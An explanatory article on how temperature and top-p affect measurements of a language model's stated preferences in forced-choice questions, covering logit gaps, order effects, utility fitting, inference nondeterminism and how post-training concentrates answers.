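# Whether a language model's stated preferences survive changes in temperature and top-p, and what that shows about its values

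## How a model's preferences are measured and what the sampling settings do

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Two settings, temperature and top-p, change the probabilities just before each draw and so control how much the answers vary.

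Researchers measure a language model's stated preferences by asking it to choose between options, such as two outcomes, two policies, or its own survival and a stranger's. Stated preferences are distinct from those inferred from the model's behaviour in a task. To judge whether getting the same stated preference at several temperatures is evidence of stable values, we first need to know how the sampling settings affect an answer. A single question is enough to show this.

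### From one question to one sampled answer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two states of the world, labeled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They told the model to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, because the prompt offers no way to decline. Several later experiments use a similar question. The 500 states in the paper are each described in a short sentence, and they range from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the Earth.

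Suppose option A is a kayak and option B is a horse. The model processes the prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. In this invented example, the logits are 3 for "A", 2 for "B", 0 for "I" (the first word of an evasive reply such as "I have no preference"), −1 for "The", and so low for all other tokens that they can be ignored. The preference gap is the difference between the logits of the two answers, here 3 − 2 = 1.

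The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. With the invented logits the formula gives these values:

| Temperature | "A" | "B" | "I" | "The" | Log-odds of "A" over "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 2 |
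| 1 | 69.6% | 25.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1 |
| 2 | 50.9% | 30.9% | 11.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |

Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. The last column follows from dividing the probability of "A" by that of "B". The denominators cancel, leaving exp((z_A − z_B) / T), so the log-odds (the natural logarithm of that ratio) equal the preference gap divided by the temperature. At temperature 1, the log-odds equal the preference gap. Dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so "A" remains more likely in every row.

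At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding returns "A" every time. It would also return "A" every time if the logits were 2.01 and 2, so the output doesn't show the size of the gap between the logits.

Unlike temperature, top-p cuts off the tail of the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it as nucleus sampling, a remedy for generated text that decays into repetition. Żatuchin (2026) states the rule formally in *The Dice Roll Method*. After temperature is applied, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and draws from that set. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "A" and "B" together hold 95.3%, so the sampler discards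 "I" and "The", and the rescaled probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. With top-p at 0.6, "A" alone meets the threshold, so "B" can never appear, although the model gave it a quarter of the probability.

Temperature and top-p interact because top-p adds up probabilities that the temperature has already changed. At temperature 2, "A" and "B" together have only 81.8% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 also keeps "I". This brings back the evasive replies that the same threshold removed at temperature 1.

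### Why the same question goes out many times

A single sampled answer is weak evidence of a model's preference. If the true probability of "A" is 73%, a researcher who asks once will get "B" and record the wrong preference 27% of the time. Ten answers still give only a rough estimate of that probability, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0 in most of their experiments.

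The researchers also swap the order of the options, because models show order effects, a tendency to pick an option for its position or label rather than its content. In their clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "B" when it had no firm preference. Counting the answers to both orders turns "always A" into an even split between the two outcomes.

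Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a learned way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that, across a wide range of models, scores fitted to the order-averaged answers predict held-out choices much better than scores fitted without the averaging. This is good evidence for averaging but weaker evidence for their interpretation, since a plain bias toward one letter would produce the same improvement. If the letter "A" got a fixed bonus in its logit whatever it stood for, the bonus would decide the answer when the preference gap was small and make no difference when the gap was large, which is also the pattern in the car example.

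Averaging over both orders prevents a bias toward one answer letter from changing which option comes out ahead, but it can make a real preference look close to indifference. Suppose the kayak's logit is 1 higher than the horse's, and the letter "A" adds 3 to the logit of whichever option it labels. At temperature 1, ignoring tokens other than "A" and "B", the model picks the kayak 98% of the time when it is option A and 12% of the time when it is option B. The average is 55%, compared with 73% if there were no letter bias.

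### From counts to scores

Percentages for separate pairs do not yet amount to a ranking of 500 outcomes. For that step Mazeika and colleagues fit a Thurstonian utility model, a statistical model from psychology that takes many pairwise choices and returns a mean score and a spread for each option. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, of mean μ and variance σ². The utilities of two outcomes x and y vary independently, and x wins a comparison whenever its value happens to come out higher. This gives

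P(x is chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A fitting procedure then searches for the means and variances whose predicted percentages lie closest to the observed ones.

Goodness of fit measures how coherent a model's preferences are. Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the horse in 80% of answers and the horse over a cloud storage account in 80%. If the square root in the formula equals 1 for every pair, each 80% corresponds to a difference of 0.84 between the means, so the kayak should sit 1.68 above the storage account and win about 95% of their direct comparisons. If the kayak does win near 95%, one scale accounts for all three pairs, but if it wins only 40%, no scale can, whatever the variances, because the kayak's mean would have to be both above and below the storage account's. In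 a related check, Mazeika and colleagues measured how often preferences form a circle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and they report less than 1% for the largest models they tested.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about ten times each. The procedure therefore starts with a random selection of pairs and fits the scores. It then queries new pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted means and few comparisons so far, refits the scores, and repeats.

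The fitted scores are computed only from the choices, so anything that affects the choices can affect the scores. The spread σ does not separate the randomness of sampling from other sources of variation, such as a difference between the two orders of the options. A model that picks the kayak 73% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and the fitting procedure cannot detect that only the sampler changed.

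### Three meanings of "stable"

The kayak and the horse give three different answers to the question whether a preference is stable under temperature.

Answer stability is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. With stray tokens again excluded, the two answer letters agree 79% of the time at temperature 0.5, 61% at temperature 1 and 53% at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding they should always agree. By this measure, the preference is very sensitive to temperature.

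A ranking is stable if the order of the options stays the same when the settings change. The kayak ranks above the horse at every temperature in the table, so this ranking is stable across that range.

Strength stability means that the size of the preference stays the same. As the temperature rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the log-odds of the sampled answers fall from 2 to 1 to 0.5, while the gap between the model's logits stays at 1. An experimenter who measures logits will therefore report no change, while one who measures the shares of sampled answers from the same model will report a large effect of temperature.

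Writers on the subject often use "stable" for all three. *Utility Engineering* uses the word for preference rankings under different option labels and for preference means under different temperatures. In both cases the statistic is a Pearson correlation between two lists of mean scores. A high correlation mostly shows that the options keep their order and relative spacing. The correlation does not change if every score in one list doubles, so it cannot detect a uniform change in strength. It also does not measure how often the model repeats a single answer.

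### Temperature 0 on a real server

In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, because it always picks the token with the highest logit. Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, states on its help page *Temperature* that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

In practice, a model at temperature 0 often does not give the same reply every time. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. He got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives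 Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The same request can produce slightly different logits because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's logits come from very long sums. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the software adds in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's logits shift slightly with other users' traffic. Many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel hardware, on the theory that whichever processor core finishes first adds its part first. Horace He shows that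 this is mostly wrong for language models, because running the same computation on the same batch gives results that agree to the last bit.

He then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of his two versions.

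Rounding has only a modest effect on forced choices. It can change a greedy answer only where the top two logits are almost equal, and a one-letter answer has one token where this can happen, compared with a thousand in a 1,000-token reply. The model will give the same letter every time if it clearly prefers one option, but its answer may change between runs if it is nearly indifferent. A few unrepeatable answers at temperature 0 are therefore probably near-ties, and aren't yet a reason to suspect that the model's preferences are erratic.

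A fixed random seed does not help at temperature 0, because it makes the sampler's draws repeatable and at that setting there are no draws, as the blogger zansara explains in an account of OpenAI's seed option. According to zansara, OpenAI promises only its best effort and returns a "fingerprint" of the serving configuration so that users can notice when something behind the model has changed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the same warning about its own seed: "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed." Żatuchin notes that outputs can also drift more slowly, because a provider can change how it batches, compresses or routes requests without giving the model a new version number.

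### Who can still change the settings

All of this assumes that the tester can set the temperature, which is no longer possible with a growing number of commercial models. The change is easiest to follow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give the date of each step.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. Users could restore the old value, but those who kept the default now sampled from a slightly shorter list of tokens, which could exclude an answer with a probability of 0.5%. With Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, Anthropic began requiring that a request set temperature or top-p but not both. It repeated the rule in its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so experiments on these models cannot test combinations of the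 two settings.

Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, went further by returning an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k (a related setting that keeps a fixed number of tokens) to a non-default value. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In August it removed the three parameters from its Python library, and in October it warned that requests with non-default values can also fail on Haiku 5.5. The launch entries for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and the Fable models do not mention the settings, so a tester has to send a request to find out whether those models accept them. Sonnet 4.6 still accepted non-default values in November 2026, when Anthropic noted that text produced with them might lack its watermark.

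OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three parameters for Opus 4.7 and returns an answer as usual, with no error message to alert the experimenter that the setting had no effect. Someone who ran a temperature sweep through it would collect several batches of answers generated under the same setting, and the model's preferences would appear stable across temperatures. Any published sweep on a recent closed model needs a check that the setting took effect, such as a free-text prompt on which high temperature ought to produce visibly more varied replies.

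Google still lists temperature among the parameters that users of its cloud service can adjust. But even where a setting is available, old results can become impossible to repeat when a provider withdraws the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the proprietary models in *Utility Engineering*, from its public service in October 2025.

Outside researchers who can't set the temperature still have two good ways to work out its effect on one-letter answers. They can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can then read the logits of "A" and "B" directly, compute the preference gap, and use the softmax formula to calculate the share of each answer at every temperature without sampling. They also control the server, so they can use arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. The other way is to use token probabilities, if the provider reports them.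 The two probabilities at temperature 1 are enough to calculate the gap. For example, 73.1% and 26.9% give log-odds of 1. Researchers can then use the gap to calculate what a temperature sweep would have found.

If a provider offers neither, a tester can only repeat the question at the default settings and count the answers. This works tolerably when the answers are divided but badly when they are lopsided. If all ten answers are "A", for example, the true share of "A" could be anything above about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the preference gap could be anything above roughly 1.

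Hidden reasoning makes the counts even harder to interpret. Users cannot switch off the "thinking" that precedes a reply on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and the text of that thinking comes back empty by default. Unlike the single draw in the kayak example, the final letter can follow hundreds of earlier draws that the tester never sees, and a different result in any of them could have led to different logits for "A" and "B".

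## Why temperature barely moves one-word choices

In the kayak and horse example, the preferred option stayed the same at all three temperatures. This holds for any choice between two one-token answers, and the proof is short.

### The rule for two answers

The log-odds of "A" over "B" equal the preference gap divided by the temperature. If we count only the replies that are "A" or "B", the two probabilities add up to 1, and solving for the first gives

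P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the gap is zero. Since T is positive, gap / T has the same sign as the gap. A positive gap therefore gives "A" more than half of the answers at every temperature, and a negative gap gives it less than half. Raising the temperature moves the share towards 50% but never past it, so it can weaken the preference in the sampled answers but not reverse it.

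How much the strength changes depends on the size of the gap:

| Preference gap | Share of "A" at T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 98% |

These are the true probabilities, but a small sample can still favor the less likely answer. With a gap of 2 and ten answers, "B" gets the majority less than 0.1% of the time at temperature 1 and about 3% of the time at temperature 2. An experimenter who sees a preference flip at high temperature should first check whether the sample was large enough.

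The rule holds only for single-token answers, because in longer ones each sampled token affects the probabilities of the next. It also assumes that the model replies with "A" or "B", which may not be the case. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that open-weight models give to each whole number when asked for a random one and told to reply with only the number. For requests between 1 and 30, the chance that an assistant model gave a bare, valid number ranged from 21% to nearly 100% among the cases kept for analysis. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that in multiple-choice tests, an instruction-tuned model's most probable first token may not match the answer it goes on to write, even when the prompt tells it to begin with the option's letter. Anyone who calculates preferences from logits should therefore check that "A" and "B" together hold most of the probability.

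### What happens to the fitted scores

The rule for one pair extends to a whole ranking. Suppose every option has a score u, and the preference gap between two options is the difference between their scores. At temperature T the log-odds are

(u_x − u_y) / T = u_x / T − u_y / T

Sampling answers at temperature T is thus equivalent to sampling them at temperature 1 with the scores u / T. If the kayak has a score of 2, the horse 1 and the cloud storage account −1.5, then doubling the temperature changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and −0.75. Every score is halved, so the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores is 1.

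The Thurstonian model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve used in this calculation. With suitable scaling, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so the conclusion barely changes. The Thurstonian model can also fit a change in temperature by changing the spreads instead of the means. It divides the difference between two means by a quantity computed from their spreads, so doubling all the spreads has the same effect as halving all the means. If the fitting software fixes the overall size of the means, a higher temperature will increase the spreads and hardly change the means.

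### The temperature check in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues fitted mean scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures, and for both models the means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. Varying the number of answers per prompt changed GPT-4o's means more than varying the temperature did.

Most of this follows from the algebra. As long as the logits stay the same, any set of preferences will pass the check, whether the model holds them firmly or leans only slightly towards one side. Passing is useful evidence that the fitting procedure works at several temperatures, but very weak evidence about the depth of the preferences, because the check was unlikely to fail.

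The correlation would have stayed high even if the change in temperature had destroyed all information about how strong the preferences were. Suppose the fitting procedure could recover only the order of the options and spaced them evenly. If the original scores followed a bell curve, their correlation with the new scores would still be √(3/π), or about 0.98. A result above 0.99 is better than that, but keeping all the information about strength rather than losing all of it raises the correlation by only about 0.02.

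The algebra doesn't guarantee the result, for two reasons. First, near temperature 0, a gap of 0.5 and a gap of 8 both produce ten "A"s out of ten. The fitting procedure then has to estimate the spacing of the options using only which option wins each comparison, and the estimate may be wrong. Second, the results are averaged over prompts. Order effects give the two versions of a question different gaps, and the average of two logistic curves doesn't simply stretch or shrink when the temperature changes. The high correlations suggest that neither problem changed the means much for these two models.

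Sample size also affects the results as we would expect statistically. If the true share of "A" is 70%, the standard error is about 46 percentage points with one answer, 14 with ten, and under 5 with a hundred. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower that share to 60%, and this 10-point change is smaller than the typical sampling error with ten answers.

A higher temperature pulls every pair towards an even split according to the same formula, so the scores all shrink together and the correlation stays the same. Sampling error raises the measured preference in some pairs and lowers it in others, which changes the options' relative positions and therefore the correlation. Each option appears in many comparisons, so some of this error averages out in the fit, but less of it does when there are few answers per prompt.

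### Why the strength often holds too

The result so far covers only the direction and ranking of preferences, not their strength. With a gap of 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the share of "A" from 88% to 73%. Many assistant models show hardly any loss because their gaps are much larger. With a gap of 8, the temperature would have to reach about 9.4 to bring the share of "A" down to 70%.

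Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of this size in GPT-4o. They asked it to produce one answer at a time from a stated distribution, such as "A" with probability 70% and "B" with probability 30%. Across 200 calls at temperature 1, it answered "A" every time. The logits of its top two answers differed by 3.75 to more than 16, depending on the task. They calculate that a gap of 14 would need a temperature near 17 to give a 70/30 split, but the service allows at most 2. Even the smallest gap would give the top answer a probability of 87% at temperature 2.

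The same thing happened on opinion questions. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short description of an American (race, sex, age, education, income and party) and had it answer survey questions as that person, on a five-point scale. They repeated each of 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. All 50 answers were identical in 57% of the combinations, and more than nine in ten were identical in 80% of them. The model was imitating opinions rather than stating its own preferences, but it produces these answers in much the same way as it does in a forced choice.

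Results for older models are more mixed. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put questions from a U.S. census survey to base models and instruction-tuned ones. A base model is a text predictor before post-training, the training that turns it into an assistant. The instruction-tuned models varied far more from question to question, with answers concentrated on some questions and spread out on others. Their answers were still generally more evenly spread than those of the U.S. population. The paper adjusts for the order of the options, which itself evens out the answers, but the variation between questions is a good reason to measure the gap for each question rather than assume it is large.

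### What post-training does to the gap

Post-training usually has several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies. Preference training then raises the probability of replies that people or other models judged better. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. The last stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and receives a numerical reward for each.

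A bit of mathematics shows how training on rewards can produce very large gaps. Developers often maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a measure of the distance between two distributions called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a weight τ. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the solution: the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(V / τ), where V is its reward. Dividing the formula for "A" by the formula for "B" and taking logarithms gives

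gap after training = gap before training + (V_A − V_B) / τ

Suppose the base model slightly favors "A", with a gap of 0.5, "A" earns 0.3 more reward than "B", and τ is 0.04. Training then adds 7.5 to the gap, making it 8, which turns a mild lean and a small difference in reward into a 99.97% preference. The answer that earned more reward determines the direction of the change, but the size also depends on τ, which the developers set to control how far the model moves from its starting point. Two developers who used the same rewards but different penalties would get models that rank the answers the same way but appear to hold that preference with very different strength.

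*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* treats the KL penalty as protection against collapse onto one answer, since every answer that had some probability before training keeps some afterwards. That is true, but a gap of 8 still leaves the losing answer with only about 0.03%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the goal of maximizing expected reward and argues that the KL penalty merely opposes it. Both descriptions fit the formula, in which the best-rewarded answer takes all the probability as τ approaches zero. However, the formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training runs stop short of it or use other objectives.

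Experiments confirm that post-training concentrates probability, though their results differ on which stage contributes most. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy, so an equal choice among five tokens gives 5. Post-trained models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The difference was greatest at the start of the reply, which is all there is in a one-word answer, and the factor there could fall from 12 to 1.2. If only two tokens were in play, a branching factor of 1.2 would correspond to a split of about 95 to 5, or a logit gap of about 3.

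Yang and colleagues also tested whether this makes models less sensitive to the sampling settings. They had models answer science and mathematics questions with written reasoning, first at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, then at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. The base version of Meta's Llama-3-70B lost 19% of its accuracy, compared with 3% for the assistant version. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the losses were 31% and 20%. Post-training reduced the sensitivity in both pairs, but the small assistant model was still quite sensitive, so small assistant models may not be as insensitive as large ones.

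To see where in training the spread disappears, researchers need copies of a model saved after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these for its OLMo models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, generating 16 replies to each prompt and measuring how different in meaning they were. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

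| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows mainly to the training data. The example replies for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader set of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think version. The last row is a useful check on the formula above. Its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, yet the replies stayed nearly as varied as the base model's, so pressure towards the best-rewarded answer doesn't always narrow the replies much in practice.

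Other work on the older OLMo-2 models gives a different breakdown. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter version (42% against 21%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter version (15% against 26%). Jang and colleagues used the share of probability on the wrong options to measure how far the answers were from a requested distribution. This distance rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

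*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared short stories written by Olmo 3 7B at three stages of training, using the same prompts at five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0 and four values of top-p. An automatic judge picked which of two candidate stories had a plot more similar to a reference story. A model's "self-similarity" is how often the judge matched one of its stories to another of its own rather than to a story by another writer. For the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, self-similarity fell from 99.2% at temperature 0.2 to 76.9% at temperature 1.0. Temperature had little effect on the models that had gone on to DPO and reinforcement learning, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three.

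We would expect this if preference training leaves few alternatives probable enough for temperature to bring out. But the evidence is indirect. A story is hundreds of tokens long, so the formula for two answers doesn't apply. The judge agreed with human readers 77% of the time, and the self-similarity score depends on which rival stories are in the pool. Thennal D K and Hatzel also left out the base model, which didn't write coherent stories, so the experiment can't show how much sensitivity supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

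### Conviction or side effect

A model that answers "A" 99.97% of the time seems to have a strong preference for A. Mazeika and colleagues interpret decisiveness in a similar way. They found that larger models choose one side more consistently across variations of the same comparison, and they take this as a sign that the models have preferences about a wider range of outcomes. If they are right, a large gap between the two options indicates a strong preference.

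But the same concentration appears when a question involves no conviction, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 30, where no answer is better than another. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and in all 15 pairs the tuned version was further from an even spread. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, this distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even, rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the highest value possible. When the reply was made to start with "Answer: ", the tuned model gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000. Top-p had little effect, as a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1 typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread.

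Gemma probably doesn't care about the number 17. Tuning also didn't push all the models toward the same number, since the probability of 17 rose in ten of the pairs and fell in five. Jang and colleagues saw similar behavior in GPT-4o, which chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random number up to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its answers. The tendency to settle on one answer seems to be more general than the preference for any particular answer.

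Two experiments by Jang and colleagues link this habit to instruction tuning rather than to extra training in general. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, and matched the requested distributions about as well as its base model (0.17 against 0.20, where lower is better). The instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. In the other experiment, they added increasing fractions of the parameter difference between the tuned and base models to the base model. As the fraction grew, the answers moved steadily further from the requested distribution, and the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

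GPT-4o also failed to vary its answers even though it had information about the target distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities, its average error was only 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it had to produce one answer per call. With the survey questions, asking directly for the distribution of American opinion cut the error from 0.46 to 0.22. A model can therefore contain information about a divided distribution and still give nearly the same answer every time. Likewise, a model that chooses "A" with near certainty in a forced-choice question may contain information that would support a much closer call.

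Yang and colleagues propose that alignment mostly steers a model towards stylistic openings, such as "Sure", after which the base model's own predictions are already narrow. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write replies, with a small assistant model supplying a single word whenever the base model's next-token prediction was uncertain. A few such words were enough to lower the branching factor. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and it fits long replies better than single-letter answers. If it is right, much of the concentration reflects a way of answering that the base model could already produce.

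Concentration can also make a model reliably wrong. Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, because the models had converged on the misconception. On other tasks, narrowing partly meant removing mistakes. Among programming solutions in the HumanEval test, less than 10% of the lost diversity was a narrowing of correct answers, compared with 57–64% in mathematics. Questions of value usually have no answer key for distinguishing the removal of mistakes from the narrowing of correct answers. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the model had adopted a position or was repeating the style of its two teachers.

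One can reasonably object to calling all this a side effect, because a language model gets whatever values it has from training, so a preference produced by training can still be real. Concentration alone also can't explain why a model favors one outcome over another when the labels are swapped. Even in the artificial tasks, GPT-4o's single answer depended on the content, changing from "A" to "B" when Jang and colleagues reversed the target from 70% "A" to 70% "B". The direction of a preference may well reflect something the model learned about the options, but the size of the gap is much harder to interpret because training can enlarge it for reasons unrelated to the question's importance.

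Developers can also train a model to have a moderate gap. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of six simulated citizens on pairs of outcomes. Their training objective is lowest when the model's probability of "A" equals the share of citizens who voted for it, so a four-to-two vote trains the model towards a gap of only 0.7. An objective that rewarded only the majority answer would have pushed the gap upwards without limit, even though the citizens' opinions were the same.

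Concentration also affects measures that seem to test more than whether a model repeats its answers. If three options have scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, sampling one answer for each of the three pairs at temperature 1 will produce a circular preference about 21% of the time. Multiplying every score by eight lowers that rate to below 0.1% without changing the ranking. Some of the decline in circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues report for larger models could therefore come from greater decisiveness, without any improvement in the underlying order.

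To check whether a large gap means anything, a researcher can compare it with the same model's gaps on arbitrary choices in the same format. If the model picks "A" with a gap of 8 when the options are two meaningless strings, a gap of 8 between two political outcomes is no evidence of conviction. If the arbitrary choices produce gaps near zero once the order of the options is balanced, the political preference deserves more attention. Changing the temperature can't distinguish these cases, because it divides both gaps by the same number.

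## How averages, rating scales and top-p can change the result

On a single prompt, changing the temperature cannot reverse which of two one-token answers is more likely. But published preference scores are usually averages over several wordings, over both orders of the options, or over the points of a rating scale. Changing the temperature can reverse the preference that an average shows, even if the most likely answer to every prompt stays the same.

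### A reversal that no single prompt shows

Suppose a researcher asks about the kayak and the horse in three wordings. The preference gap is +5 in the kayak's favor when the question asks which option the model would "prefer", but −0.5 when it asks which the model would "select" and −0.5 again when it asks which the model would "rather have". The logistic formula gives the kayak these shares:

| Temperature | "Prefer" | "Select" | "Rather have" | Average |
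|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 16% | 16% | 44% |
| 0.46 | over 99.9% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 38% | 38% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 44% | 44% | 60% |
| 5 | 73% | 48% | 48% | 56% |

As the temperature changes, no single wording crosses 50%, but the average across wordings does. Researchers will therefore report that the model prefers the horse if they use greedy decoding and the kayak if they sample at temperature 1.

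At temperature 0, each wording counts equally however small its gap, and two of the three favor the horse. At high temperatures, the shares all lie close to 50%, where the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the average follows the mean of the three gaps, which is +1.33 and favors the kayak. Whenever the majority of wordings and the mean gap favor different options, the average must cross 50% at some temperature in between.

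The researcher can avoid the reversal by averaging the gaps instead of the shares. Temperature divides the mean gap by a positive number, so the sign stays the same. But one wording with an extreme gap can then outweigh many with small gaps, and post-training can make a gap extreme for reasons unrelated to the options. Reporting the gap for each wording is safer because it shows readers that the results differ between wordings.

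Reversals observed in experiments are hard to attribute to averaging. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in 14 scenarios at temperatures 0, 1 and 2. The majority choice changed in the same two scenarios for every model. In one, patient B had one more drink a day than patient A, and in the other, B had one more dependent. With ten answers per model at the added temperatures, sampling error alone could reverse the majority in a near-tie. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, also reasons before it answers, so the rule for one-token answers doesn't apply to it.

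### Averaging over the two orders

Averaging over both orders of the options is a special case, because changing the temperature can't reverse the preference in an average of two prompts. Let g₁ be the kayak's gap when it is option A and g₂ its gap when it is option B. The logistic curve is symmetric around zero, so the kayak's average share is above 50% exactly when g₁ + g₂ is positive. Temperature divides both gaps by the same number, so it doesn't change the sign of their sum. This is another reason the temperature check in *Utility Engineering*, which averaged over the two orders, was likely to pass.

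The averaged preference can still strengthen before it weakens as temperature rises. In the earlier example of letter bias, the kayak's logit was 1 higher than the horse's and the letter "A" added 3, so g₁ = 4 and g₂ = −2. Under greedy decoding the model always answers "A", so the average is exactly 50%. It rises to 51% at temperature 0.5, 55% at temperature 1 and 57% at temperature 2, then falls back to 55% at temperature 5. Raising the temperature strengthens the measured preference at first because it weakens the letter bias that was masking it.

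Mazeika and colleagues take a model's habit of always answering "A" or always answering "B" as a sign of indifference, and they note that it becomes rarer in larger models. If the model were indifferent, g₁ and g₂ would cancel and the average would be 50% at every temperature. If the letter bias were hiding a small preference, the average would move away from 50% as the temperature rose. Varying the temperature can therefore distinguish the two cases, but only with many answers. With ten answers per order, the standard error of the average in the kayak example is about 5.5 percentage points at temperature 1, slightly more than the 5-point lean. Logits give the preference without the letter bias directly, as half the sum of the two gaps, (4 − 2) / 2 = 1.

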